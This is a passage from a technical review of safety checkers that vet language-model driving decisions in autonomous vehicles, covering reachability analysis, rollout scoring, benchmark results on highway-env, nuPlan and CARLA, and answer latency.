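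The braking rule forbids abrupt braking without justification. The researchers count executing the fallback as the only justification, so a proposal may never brake abruptly, even when there is a good reason to. The speed rule combines four limits, which depend on the lane, the field of view, the type of vehicle and its braking ability.

### Computing the reachable set

For this computation, the checker treats the ego vehicle as a point with a position and speed along and across the lane. The vehicle can accelerate by up to 6 m/s² forward or backward and 4 m/s² sideways, and its top speed is 30 m/s. From 20 m/s, it can be anywhere from 17 to 23 m ahead after one second, with a speed between 14 and 26 m/s. Under "decelerate", the range of possible positions shrinks to 17 to 19.9 m.

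Let R_k(φ) be the set of states the car can reach after k steps while avoiding all other vehicles and satisfying the formula φ. The proposal passes if

R_k(φ) ≠ ∅ for every k from 0 to h

where ∅ is the empty set and h the number of steps in the horizon.

SanDRA computes these sets with a method that Lercher and Althoff (2024), in *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*, developed for motion planning in general. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small diagram that keeps track of how much of the formula the car has fulfilled so far. It then repeats three operations at each time step:

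1. It moves the whole set forward under every permitted acceleration.
2. It splits the set wherever a condition in the formula matters, and discards the parts for which the automaton has no permitted next move.
3. It merges the remaining pieces to keep their number manageable.

An earlier method split the set along every condition at every step and checked the formula only at the end. Checking along the way saves time because the program stops exploring states that already violate the formula. For example, if a rule forbids an event, the program doesn't need to compute what could follow that event.

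The result also depends on how the other vehicles' motion is predicted. A most-likely prediction gives each vehicle a single path, driven at constant speed in the highway tests. A set-based prediction blocks the whole region a vehicle could occupy, here with accelerations of up to 12 m/s².

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, 25 m behind a car doing 12 m/s, and the model proposes to keep speed. In the highway tests, the checker looked 3 seconds ahead with most-likely prediction. The leader moves 36 m in that time, which puts its rear bumper 61 m from the ego vehicle's starting point, and the ego vehicle covers 60 m. The checker accepts the proposal because the vehicles are still one meter apart after 3 seconds, although the gap is closing at 8 m/s.

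With set-based prediction, the horizon was 1.6 seconds. The leader might brake to a stop within 6 m, so the road is blocked from 31 m onward, and an ego vehicle that keeps its speed of 20 m/s travels 32 m in that time. The checker vetoes "keep" and passes "decelerate", because even braking at 1 m/s² keeps the ego vehicle short of 31 m until the horizon ends. But if the leader does stop within 6 m, a collision is unavoidable, because the ego vehicle needs 33.3 m to stop at 6 m/s² and has only 31 m. The checker doesn't detect this collision because it would happen after the 1.6-second horizon.

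**The distance rule catches dangers that the short horizon misses.** It requires a 35 m gap in this situation, so it vetoes every proposal at once. The formula for d_safe accounts for both cars braking to a standstill, however long that takes.

A longer horizon also has a drawback, because the stretch of road a car could occupy grows quickly with time. A car that starts at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 12 m/s² could be anywhere in a 31 m stretch after 1.6 seconds. After 3 seconds, with no cap on its speed, the stretch is nearly 100 m long. Pek and Althoff warn that this growth leads checkers to reject many planned motions, which is probably why Lin and colleagues used the shorter horizon for set-based prediction, although they give no reason.

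### The intersection case in detail

In the intersection case from the first section, the horizon was 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. Lin and colleagues first checked GPT-4o's proposals against the most likely movements of the other vehicles.

For "accelerate and move to the right lane", the reachable set was already small at step 23. At step 24, the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covered the rest of the set, leaving it empty, so the checker vetoed the proposal. With a slightly shorter horizon, the checker might have approved it. "Keep speed and move to the right lane" also led to an empty set because of collisions.

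The reachable set for "decelerate and stay in lane" never became empty, even when the checker switched to set-based prediction, so the proposal passed. A trajectory planner then searched inside the set and found an exact path the car could follow, which was faster than searching the whole space.

When the researchers added the traffic rules, this set also became empty, because the car could not restore the legal distance without braking abruptly. Both the vetoed proposal and the fallback slowed the car, but only the fallback was allowed to brake abruptly.

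### Collisions on the simulated highway

Lin and colleagues compared four variants of SanDRA with DiLu in highway-env. The variants used each type of prediction with and without the traffic rules. The researchers used GPT-4o and instructed it not to change lanes too often. DiLu could not add to its memory during the test. In each of three traffic settings, they ran each of ten random seeds three times, for 30 runs per setting. Each seed fixes a starting situation. A run succeeded if it ended without a collision.

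| Success rate | 4 lanes, density 2 | 4 lanes, density 3 | 5 lanes, density 3 | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 67 of 90 |
| SanDRA, most-likely, no rules | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 72 of 90 |
| SanDRA, most-likely, with rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 89 of 90 |
| SanDRA, set-based, no rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90 of 90 |
| SanDRA, set-based, with rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90 of 90 |

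In the easiest setting, SanDRA with most-likely prediction and no rules crashed in five of 30 runs, while DiLu, which has no formal checker, crashed in two. That difference could easily be chance, as could SanDRA's five-run lead across all three settings combined. The results therefore do not show that the checker made driving safer when it assumed that other cars would keep their speed. If that forecast is poor, the checker can approve dangerous maneuvers even though its calculation is exact.

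Adding the rules to the most-likely prediction cut crashes from 18 to one, probably because the distance rule allows for sudden braking, which the constant-speed prediction ignores. That one formula prevented nearly as many crashes as the full set-based prediction, but with far more emergency braking.

Set-based prediction had no collisions with or without the rules. The difference from DiLu is too large to be luck, but the test was small. Each run lasted 30 steps of 0.2 seconds, so the 90 runs of each variant add up to nine minutes of driving. Repeating a seed also adds less information than testing a new starting situation. If the 90 runs count as 30 independent ones, a system that crashed in nearly 10% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of having no collisions. Highway-env's drivers follow a formula that produces mostly smooth braking, so the tests rarely required the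 margin that the 12 m/s² assumption provides.

The safest variants did not drive smoothly. With set-based prediction and no rules, the car complied with the rule on abrupt braking in only 14 to 16 of 30 steps on average. Adding the rules raised this to between 23 and 25. Compliance with the distance rule was much better than DiLu's, at 28.4 steps in the easiest setting compared with 15.7.

Some of the reported figures contradict each other. DiLu's 28 successful runs in the easiest setting would alone give an average of 28.0 collision-free steps, but the table reports 27.7. For set-based prediction with rules in the same setting, the three compliance figures imply that the car obeyed all the rules in at least 23.7 steps, but the table reports 20.8. These discrepancies do not affect the main comparison of collisions, but they make the smaller differences in rule compliance less trustworthy.

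### What the word "provably" covers

Lin and colleagues describe SanDRA's approved actions as "provably safe". The difficulty is that computing the exact reachable set is generally infeasible. The checker computes a larger set that is certain to contain it:

R_k(φ) ⊇ R_k^e(φ)

where R_k^e(φ) is the exact set. Some of the extra states come from treating the car as a point. A point can slide sideways while standing still, for instance, and a car cannot.

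If the larger set is empty, the exact set must be empty too, so a veto proves that no path can carry out the proposal under the assumed conditions. With set-based prediction, this means that no single path avoids every place where another vehicle might be, but the maneuver might not actually have ended in a crash. If the larger set is not empty, the exact set might still be, because a real car might be unable to reach any of the remaining states. Vetoes are therefore better supported than approvals, although a safety checker most needs its approvals to be reliable.

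Lercher and Althoff write that computing the reachable set prepares for motion planning but does not replace it. The set narrows the search, but the planner must still find a path inside it and make sure that the path obeys the rules. If the planner finds no such path in time, the car should switch to a fallback path it has already computed.

Pek and Althoff designed such a fallback around "invariably safe" states, from which the car can avoid collisions forever. They too cannot compute the exact set of these states, so they use a smaller set inside it. A state belongs to the smaller set if the car has enough room either to brake behind the vehicle ahead or to swerve into the next lane. This approximation is conservative, since every state in the smaller set is safe under the assumptions.

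Swerving can require less room than braking. The gap needed to swerve is the distance the ego vehicle covers while changing lanes, minus the distance the car ahead covers in the same time during an emergency stop. With the parameters of Pek and Althoff's test car, a car following another, both at 12.5 m/s, needs a gap of about 3.8 m to swerve and 7.7 m to brake. In one of their experiments, the car could therefore wait one time step longer to swerve than to brake.

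The car may follow a planned path only if the path begins with a part verified as safe and continues with a fallback that ends in an invariably safe state. The proof that this keeps the car safe works by induction:

- **Start:** The car is standing still. If it cannot verify its first plan, it stays where it is.
- **Each later cycle:** The car is following a verified plan that includes a fallback. If it can verify a new plan, it switches to that one. Otherwise it continues with the old plan and its fallback, which remain safe.

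With this scheme, an unreliable approval of a maneuver does no harm, because the car still has its previous fallback if the planner cannot turn the maneuver into a verified path.

Pek and Althoff tested the scheme in 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series, without a collision. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and swung from side to side toward a foam dummy car, and the fallback stopped the BMW in front of it. They also ran the check on recordings of a human driving in city traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations and would have triggered the fallback in the other 101. Slightly fewer than half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. Most of the unjustified ones occurred because the software didn't model right-of-way rules, and some because the solver failed.

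SanDRA's guarantee depends on having a fallback of this kind. The first version of the paper gave stopping on the highway shoulder as an example of a safe final state. The revised version instead proposes switching to a proven-safe adaptive cruise controller at the end of the horizon. In the intersection case, the car did have a planned fail-safe path to a standstill.

The highway tests had no such path. The fallback was only the harder-braking version of SLOWER, and Lin and colleagues do not report checking that this action would avoid a collision before the car relied on it. The induction also lacked its base case, because the cars began at speed and often too close to the vehicle ahead.

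One variant's only crash illustrates the consequence. The first version of the paper explains that interventions could come too late with most-likely prediction, even when the rules are included. According to the revised version, the fallback can fail when the car already has no safe action. If the induction had applied and its assumptions had held, the car could never have entered such a situation. The 100% success rates with set-based prediction are therefore experimental results that do not follow from the proof.

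The substitute fallback may also have braked unrealistically hard. It used a speed step of 15 m/s and a response time constant of 0.6 seconds. If the simulated car's acceleration is the speed difference divided by the time constant, as is usual, it starts braking at 15/0.6 = 25 m/s². This is more than four times the limit in SanDRA's own reachability analysis and more than a road car can achieve. DiLu had no fallback, so some of SanDRA's advantage may come from stronger braking. Giving DiLu the same emergency braking, triggered by a simple distance threshold, would have tested this.

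Even with a proper fallback, the guarantee holds only if the car detects other road users as soon as they come into view and follows its planned path closely, and if the others stay within the predicted limits. In their road tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that other vehicles accelerate or brake by at most 5 m/s², but a hard emergency stop on a dry road exceeds that limit. Their fallback also ignores cars behind in the same lane, because the law makes those drivers responsible for keeping their distance.

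Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) say in *No More Traffic Tickets*, the tutorial from which SanDRA takes its safety concept, that an automated car can fully control its compliance with traffic rules unless other road users break them. If a verified car collides, its operator should be able to show that someone else broke a rule. That would help settle liability, but it would not protect the passengers from a driver who runs a red light.

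## Simulated rollouts as checkers

SanDRA's checker checks all the ways of carrying out a maneuver together. A checker can instead run a rollout, which is a short simulation of one particular way, such as braking at a set strength, and score the result. This takes less computation. The score can include progress and comfort as well as collisions, so a low score does not always mean that a proposal is dangerous.

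### PlanAgent and the score behind it

*PlanAgent* (2024) uses a VLM to configure a conventional planner. The model reasons about the scene from a top-down map and a text description of the lanes, decides how the car should move sideways and forward, and writes the planner's settings. PlanAgent then runs a short simulation of the planner and scores the result. If the score is below 0.75, the model configures the planner again, up to three tries in total. The third planner drives the car even if it also fails the check.

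The simulation comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with no language model. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. At each step, PDM-Closed forecasts the paths of other road users at constant speed. It then generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each for 4 seconds, and picks the highest-scoring one. If the car would collide within 2 seconds even on that path, it makes an emergency stop.

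Dauner and colleagues give the parts of the score and their weights in the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2023):

score = NC · DAC · DDC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

The first three terms are multipliers, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero.

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, ½ if it hits a fixed object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
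- **DAC (drivable area)** is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- **DDC (driving direction)** is ½ if the car drives more than 2 m into oncoming traffic, 0 if it drives more than 6 m, and 1 otherwise.
- **TTC (time to collision)** is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.95 seconds and 0 otherwise.
- **EP (progress)** runs from 0 to 1 and compares the distance covered with that of the best candidate that violates none of the multipliers.
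- **C (comfort)** is 1 if acceleration and similar values stay within limits and 0 otherwise.

With these weights, a pass mark of 0.75 makes the time-to-collision test compulsory, because a plan that fails it can score at most 7/12, or 0.58. A plan that fails only the comfort test can still score 0.83 and pass. A safe and comfortable plan fails if it makes less than 40% of the best possible progress, so the checker would veto some plans only because they are too slow.

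The direction term also penalizes passing a parked truck, which drivers sometimes need to do. Passing one usually means driving more than 2 m in the oncoming lane, which caps the score at 0.5. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) turns this penalty off for overtaking and accident scenes because the car has to use the oncoming lane there.

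### Results on nuPlan

Both systems are tested on nuPlan, a benchmark of 15-second scenarios from recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In its closed-loop tests, the other vehicles either replay the recording or follow a simple driving formula. PlanAgent outperformed earlier planners in these tests, but the standard set of scenarios, Val14, leaves little room for improvement because PDM-Closed already scores about 92 out of 100 on it.

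*LLM-Assist* (Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, which produced only small gains. The system called a language model only when all of PDM-Closed's candidates scored poorly, and queried it until a plan passed or the queries ran out. If no plan passed, it used the highest-scoring attempt. This rule is better than PlanAgent's, which uses the last attempt even if an earlier one scored higher. When GPT-3 adjusted the planner's settings, the average score rose from 92.51 to 93.05 in replayed traffic and from 91.79 to 92.20 in reactive traffic. The collision score rose from 98.05% to 98.31%, a difference of about three of the 1,114 scenarios. When GPT-3 wrote the path itself, the score in replayed traffic fell to 90.11, below that of the planner alone.

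Flaws in the benchmark can have a larger effect than such differences. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them, the low score came from a simulation error, such as the car starting off the road or an object suddenly appearing in front of it. In another eight, the simulated drivers did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. More than half of the apparent failures therefore had little to do with planning.

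### Choosing the mildest version of a maneuver

Sun and colleagues use rollouts mainly to adjust the model's choice. In their system, Reason–Imagine–Act, the LLM DeepSeek V3.2 picks an action template, and the program supplies variants of it. "Speed up", "speed down" and "stop" each have soft, normal and hard versions. "Maintain speed" allows a change of 1 km/h in either direction, and a lane change can be 3 km/h slower or faster than normal. "Normal behavior" has four versions, from keeping speed to stopping.

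A world model then predicts one second of driving for each variant. This neural network takes in the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and nearby road users, along with the lanes and traffic lights. At each step, it predicts how the scene will change after a given action, adds that change to the current state, and continues from the result. Sun and colleagues trained it on driving in CARLA. They added random deviations to an expert driver's actions so that the data would include near-collisions, and kept the moments just before each failure.

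The program scores each predicted second with a cost, where lower is better:

cost = p_crit + p_dist + p_lane

- p_crit = 100 if d_min < 3, and 0 otherwise
- p_dist = max(0, 8 − d_min)²
- p_lane = 2 · max(0, l_max − 2.8) during a lane change, and 8 · max(0, l_max − 1.5) otherwise

Here d_min is the closest predicted distance to another road user and l_max the largest sideways offset, both in meters. Before the lane term, three variants would score as follows:

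| Closest approach | p_crit | p_dist | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 100 | 30.25 | 130.25 |
| 5 m | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program would pick the third variant. It would still pick that variant if the car drifted 2.5 m sideways without a lane change, because the drift adds only 8 points. In a 3.5 m lane, that drift would put most of the car in the next lane.

This checker usually changes only how the car carries out the maneuver the model picked. Suppose the model picks "speed up" and the soft, normal and hard versions bring the car within 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0 m of another vehicle. The costs are 23.04, 24.01 and 25, so the car accelerates softly. Braking might be much safer, but the program does not simulate it because it belongs to another template. Only the hard rules can override the model's choice. One triggers the emergency brake for frontal collisions, and another applies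 if every variant violates a critical threshold.

The cost also leaves out closing speed and anything more than a second away. For example, a car driving at 20 m/s toward a stationary vehicle 29 m ahead will still be 9 m away after one second if it keeps its speed, so the cost is 0. But the car needs 33.3 m to stop at SanDRA's braking limit of 6 m/s², so a collision is already unavoidable unless it can brake harder or swerve. The hard rule for frontal collisions might catch this case, but the paper does not give the rule's threshold.

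In tests on unseen data, the world model's predicted positions were off by an average of 0.34 m over one second and 0.85 m at the end of it. Sun and colleagues argue that this is accurate enough to rank a few variants, but they did not measure how often the ranking was right. Near the 3 m limit, a small error can greatly change a variant's penalty. A predicted gap of 3.4 m gives a penalty of about 21, but if the true gap is 2.6 m, the penalty should be about 129.

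### A thousand trips in CARLA

Sun and colleagues compared the full system with the same LLM without the world model, with CARLA's built-in driver (Traffic Manager), and with MADA, an earlier LLM-driven agent.

| 1,000 trips each | Route completed | Arrived | Trips with a collision | Hard brakes per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.05% | 51.10% | 0.20% | 24.58 |
| LLM without world model | 61.21% | 30.20% | 0.40% | 207.41 |
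| Traffic Manager | 46.47% | 13.40% | 16.00% | 33.80 |
| MADA | 21.88% | 22.40% | 53.00% | 289.40 |

With the world model, the car completed more of its route and braked hard far less often. The effect on collisions is unknown, because the LLM collided on only four trips without the rollouts (0.40%) and two with them (0.20%), a difference that could easily be chance. The remaining problem was reaching the destination. Even the full system failed to arrive on 489 trips, at most two of them because of collisions.

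MADA's figures are inconsistent unless the paper counts a trip as an arrival before the route is complete. Otherwise, arriving on 22.4% of its trips means it completed at least 22.4% of the route on average.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the rollouts. The world model gives Traffic Manager, which steers and brakes for the LLM, four warnings about gaps, time to collision, lane position and fixed obstacles. Traffic Manager converts them into a risk score. At high risk, it follows at 5 m and slows by at least 30%. At low risk, it follows at 1.8 m. Sun and colleagues say that without these warnings it tends to drive conservatively. Removing the world model therefore removed both the check and the feedback to the LLM, and also changed how the controller drove. Some of the 19-point gain in route completion may come from a less cautious controller. A version that kept the warnings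 but always chose the normal variant would have separated these effects.

### A fixed pass mark for every path

*AutoAgent0* uses a version of the PDM-Closed score as a true veto, rejecting any path from the driving network that scores below 0.43. If none passes, the VLM (Opus 5 in the main tests) selects up to five recovery maneuvers and gives each a probability, which the program uses to decide how many versions of it to try. A bypass on the left, for instance, can shift the car by 0.4 to 4 m and run at 6 to 18 m/s. The same checker scores each version, and the car carries out the best one that passes. If none passes after at most three calls to the VLM, the car brakes, even if braking scores below 0.43.

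The score is

score = NC · DAC · VRU · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK) / 12

NC is again the collision test. DAC is again the drivable-area test, but it now gives ½ for a path that ends on the shoulder. VRU is 0 if a path fails the time-to-collision test because of a pedestrian, and high scores on the other terms cannot make up for this. EP is the distance covered relative to the distance covered at 5 m/s. LK replaces comfort and is 1 if the path ends within 1.5 m of the center of a lane.

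The collision test covers the next 1.5 seconds for vehicles and fixed objects and the next 3 seconds for pedestrians. If the car needs longer than that to stop, the test covers its stopping time plus half a second. For example, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s stops in 2.5 seconds, so the test covers 3 seconds. The horizon therefore grows with speed, unlike the one-second horizon in Reason–Imagine–Act.

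The pass mark is slightly above 5/12 (0.417), so a path cannot pass if two of the last three terms are zero. It can pass with one at zero, including, for vehicles, the time-to-collision test. A path that fails this test needs 5·EP + 2·LK to reach 5.16. If it ends in its lane, it passes only if EP is at least 0.63, which means covering about 12.6 m in the 4 seconds of a typical path. The score therefore lets progress make up for a near-collision with a vehicle.

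The score also makes it hard to pull over. A path ending on the shoulder gets a multiplier of ½. If it also ends more than 1.5 m from the center of the nearest lane, as it usually would, it can score at most ½ · 10/12 = 0.417, just below the pass mark.

The checker also tests only the early part of a recovery maneuver. A bypass takes 6 seconds by default, but because a stationary car has no stopping time, the collision test for vehicles covers only the first 1.5 seconds. At the checker's acceleration limit of 3.5 m/s², the car can move only about 4 m in that time. The time-to-collision test extends at most one second further. For the rest of the bypass, the car depends on the guards that monitor a maneuver as it happens.

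The researchers tested six pass marks on 34 routes:

| Pass mark | Successful routes | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 22 | 0 | 12 |

With the strictest checker, the car had no collisions but failed to finish in time on more than a third of the routes. The differences between the pass marks of 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45 are small enough to be chance. Collisions rose from two to five between 0.43 and 0.45, although a stricter pass mark should not cause more of them.

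### Fail2Drive and NavSafe-∞

The main tests used two benchmarks of unusual events. Fail2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, pairs each of 100 ordinary routes with a matching route that has an unfamiliar hazard. NavSafe-∞ has 280 scenarios in a photorealistic simulator. On both, the driving score is the share of the task completed, multiplied by penalties for violations. Success requires finishing without a collision or other serious violation. Results are averages over three runs of each test.

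| Benchmark and driving network | Driving score alone | With AutoAgent0 | Success alone | With AutoAgent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, UniAD | 45.8 | 68.8 | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Fail2Drive, SparseDriveV2 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 63.4% | 83.4% |
| Fail2Drive, BridgeDrive | 86.8 | 88.7 | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| NavSafe-∞, LTF | 53.0 | 74.8 | 27.7% | 60.5% |
| NavSafe-∞, DiffusionDrive | 44.8 | 70.9 | 21.0% | 52.3% |
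| NavSafe-∞, SparseDriveV2 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 48.8% | 63.6% |

Every network improved, and the weaker ones improved most. But part of the gain on Fail2Drive comes from better sensing. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, whereas AutoAgent0 adds lidar and BridgeDrive's object detector, with extra modules trained to find pedestrians and fixed obstacles. BridgeDrive is the fairest comparison because it already has lidar. Its success rate rose from 75.0% to 85.3% on the unfamiliar routes, but only from 95.0% to 95.3% on the ordinary ones. BridgeDrive alone did slightly better than SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0.

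The ride on NavSafe-∞ was rougher with AutoAgent0. SparseDriveV2 met the comfort limits in 93.4% of segments on its own and in 76.0% with AutoAgent0, and the rates for the other two networks fell by even more.

In a separate test without recovery maneuvers, the checker could only reject SparseDriveV2's paths and brake. Collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but success also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the car avoided collisions but then got stuck. With more accurate object detection, braking alone reached 74.0% success and 0.050 collisions per route. Adding recovery maneuvers raised success to 83.4% but also raised collisions to 0.145, because driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

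### Rollouts compared with distance rules

A following-distance rule applies only to the car ahead, but a rollout can also detect a collision with crossing traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 m from an intersection at 10 m/s and another car is approaching from the side, 24 m away at 8 m/s. Both would reach the crossing point in 3 seconds. PDM-Closed's 4-second rollout would show the collision, but the one-second rollout in Reason–Imagine–Act would end with the cars about 26 m apart and give a cost of 0.

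The distance rule detects tailgating better than a constant-speed forecast does. If two cars drive at 10 m/s with 8 m between them, the forecast keeps the gap at 8 m, and the cost in Reason–Imagine–Act is 0. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of safe-distance formulas, accounts for the possibility that the lead car brakes suddenly, as SanDRA's distance rule does. With the values used in *AutoAgent0*, including a one-second response time, RSS requires a gap of 22.75 m.

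SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded on 63.8% of 160 Fail2Drive routes, each run once. RSS lowered this to 55.6% and two MPC systems lowered it to 48.8% and 56.3%, while AutoAgent0 raised it to 83.8%. In one example, an MPC system braked behind an obstacle and stood still until time ran out, whereas AutoAgent0 drove around it.

This is not a fair test of the distance rule on its own. RSS could replace the network's path with its own braking path only if that path passed AutoAgent0's checker and got a higher rollout score. This defeats much of the purpose of a rule that allows for sudden braking by the car ahead. In one scene with animals crossing the road, RSS would have braked, but the original path scored higher and the car hit the animals. The other systems also could not choose freely from AutoAgent0's recovery maneuvers. With braking as its only response, AutoAgent0's own checker reached 60.0%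 in the earlier test, not far above RSS, although the routes and object detection differed. Recovery and better detection therefore probably account for most of the 28-point lead over RSS, and the choice between rollout and distance rule for less of it.

### Errors that come from the forecast

A rollout can be only as good as its forecast of other road users. In *AutoAgent0*, the checker assumes that vehicles keep their current steering and acceleration and that stationary pedestrians stay where they are. It therefore gives no warning of a person about to step off the curb. The world model of Sun and colleagues can learn how others react, but if drivers in its training data always made room, it may predict that other drivers will always make room.

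Hallgarten and colleagues built 80 harder scenarios by adding obstacles, pedestrians and lane changes to nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, partly because it cannot change lanes. In the ten scenarios where pedestrians start to cross as the car approaches, it scored 48, while a much simpler planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead scored 66. With so few scenarios, one or two crashes could account for the gap. Still, PDM-Closed gained no advantage from simulating 15 options when its forecast missed the main danger.

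**Testing more candidates can make the result worse.** Sharan and colleagues raised the number of PDM-Closed's candidates from 15 to 8,505 by varying settings such as following distance and acceleration. The planner's score on nuPlan fell from 92.51 to 77.78, and the share of scenarios that met the time-to-collision limit fell from 93.11% to 62.89%, though progress improved slightly. They suspect the constant-speed forecast is the cause. With thousands of candidates, some will look safe only because the forecast is wrong, and a planner that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to select one of these.

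The same problem could affect any system that keeps generating proposals until one passes. AutoAgent0 may be a mild example. When the program began searching over different versions of the VLM's chosen maneuver, collisions rose from 0.125 to 0.200 per route, while the success rate hardly changed (77.0% to 77.3%). But collisions returned to 0.125 when the researchers kept the search and allowed the VLM more attempts, so the rise may have been chance.

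## Answers that come late, malformed or not at all

A checker judges a maneuver against the scene data it is given, which may be out of date by the time the model answers. If the model takes five seconds, a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) travels 125 m before the answer arrives, and the gap the model chose may have closed. If the program reads the scene again before checking the answer, the maneuver may be pointless by then, but the checker can still veto it if it has become dangerous. If the program reuses the scene from the prompt, the checker may approve a maneuver that is no longer safe.

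Most of the experiments cannot show this difference, because highway-env pauses until it receives an action. The scene in the prompt is still current when the answer arrives, however long the model takes.

### How long the answers take

Wang and colleagues report that their system took 1.7 s on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 s, compared with 55.5 s for DriveLikeAHuman. DriveLikeAHuman was slow mainly because it reasoned step by step with the language model at every control step, whereas their system called GPT-4 only at every fifth. Those calls went over the internet, and they do not specify the planner's hardware.

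The 1.7 s is probably an average over all control steps, so it would understate the wait for an answer. A mean of 1.7 s and a standard deviation of 2.7 s would result if the planner alone took about 0.35 s and every fifth step, which includes a call to GPT-4, took about 7 s.

The SanDRA paper and *AutoAgent0* time the model separately from the checker:

| System | Model | Where it ran | Time per answer | Distance at 25 m/s |
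|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanDRA | GPT-4o | cloud | 5.56 s (mean) | 139 m |
| SanDRA | small Qwen3 | desktop with an RTX 5090 | 0.67 s (mean) | 17 m |
| AutoAgent0 | Qwen3.5-9B | shared L40S | 8.89 s (median) | 222 m |
| AutoAgent0 | Opus 5 | remote API | 4.69 s (median) | 117 m |
| AutoAgent0 | GPT-6 Astra | remote API | 4.36 s (median) | 109 m |

Lin and colleagues call their fastest model Qwen3-0.8B where they report its speed but Qwen3-8B where they describe its training, so its size is unclear. Some answers took far longer than the average, but the runtime chart omits outliers and runs of more than 30 s.

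A model that runs locally can still be slow to answer. The *AutoAgent0* test replayed the same 20 recovery decisions through each model, and the local Qwen3.5-9B was the slowest. It had to process two camera images per request on a shared graphics card, without some of the software that would have sped it up.

The checkers are much faster than any of these models. SanDRA's check took 0.033 s on average. AutoAgent0's check took a median of 0.012 s for a single path and 0.079 s for a batch.

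### Checking every option without the model

Lin and colleagues also ran the checker on all twelve action pairs in random order, without a language model. This took longer than checking the model's three proposals but less time than the model took to generate them. Even at 0.033 s per pair, twelve checks would take 0.4 s.

SanDRA therefore does not need the language model to find a safe maneuver. The checker could go through the whole menu more than a dozen times before GPT-4o answers. The model's remaining job is to choose among the safe options, for instance by weighing a passenger's request or deciding whether an object on the road calls for a lane change or a stop. A fixed rule such as "take the fastest safe option and stay in lane if possible" could do some of this too. Lin and colleagues report only how long the exhaustive check takes, not how a car using it would drive, so their test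 does not measure how much the model's choice adds. They take the result as a reason to make language models faster.

The checker could also run before the model, testing all twelve pairs and giving it only those that pass. The list would be out of date by the time the model answered, so the program would have to check the chosen pair again, which would take about 0.03 s.

### What the car does while it waits

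SanDRA's fallback covers late and unusable answers as well as vetoes, but the paper does not specify when an answer counts as late. The car made five decisions per second in the highway tests, and with a strict limit of 0.2 s, typical answers from both GPT-4o and the small Qwen3 would be too late.

On a real road, the car would have to keep following an older approved plan while it waited for an answer. The highway checks covered only 1.6 to 3 seconds, less than GPT-4o's average answer time, so the plan would usually run out before the next answer came. Passengers might hardly notice if an adaptive cruise controller then took over, but if the fallback were braking to a standstill, the car would keep stopping and starting.

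AutoAgent0's simulation pauses while it waits for a recovery call to Opus 5. The twelve profiled routes contain about ten minutes of simulated driving and 60 of these calls, with a median wait of 4.18 s, so the simulation was paused for roughly four minutes in total. Even the ordinary driving network was too slow for real time on this hardware, with a median planning time of 0.4 s in a simulation that moves in steps of 0.05 s.

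For a less urgent task, AutoAgent0 can let the simulation continue while it waits for the VLM. When the camera and lidar data conflict over an object, the program can query the VLM about whether the object is real. It discards any answer that is malformed, uncertain or too old, or that no longer matches an object it is tracking.

*AutoAgent0* also tests an adapted version of AESOP, an earlier system that plans for the delay in the language model's answer. When a scene looks unusual, AESOP uses a language model to decide whether to drive on or head for a stopping area. Until the answer arrives, the planner uses only controls that keep all of these options open. If the model takes more than one second of simulated time, the car brakes. With the adapted system, the car succeeded on 48.8% of routes, compared with 63.8% for the driving network alone. According to *AutoAgent0*, the adapted system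 may have intervened too often for these scenarios, so the drop is not a measure of the time limit's effect.

### Committing to a forecast early

In *Steins; Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) have the language model decide several seconds ahead and attach conditions to its decision. For each available highway-env action, a program generates several short futures. In one, traffic continues normally. In others, a nearby car brakes hard, cuts in or rushes up from behind, or a hazard such as a blocked lane appears. A fixed formula scores the futures, and the model picks one from a shortlist.

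The model produces a forecast that the car can reuse for a set number of seconds. The forecast contains an action, a fallback, and conditions on the gap ahead and the time to collision. For example, the model might choose to accelerate for four seconds as long as the gap stays above 12 m and the time to collision stays at or above 2 s. If the car ahead brakes and the time to collision drops to 1.8 s, the runtime (the program that carries out the forecast) discards it, uses a fallback action and requests a new one. The runtime does the same if the forecast expires or the scene differs too much from the one predicted. In the tests, the car made one decision per second, so a danger that arose just after a check could go unnoticed for almost a second.

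Qiu and Schotten measure the benefit as effective lag:

L_eff = L_sel + L_dec − H

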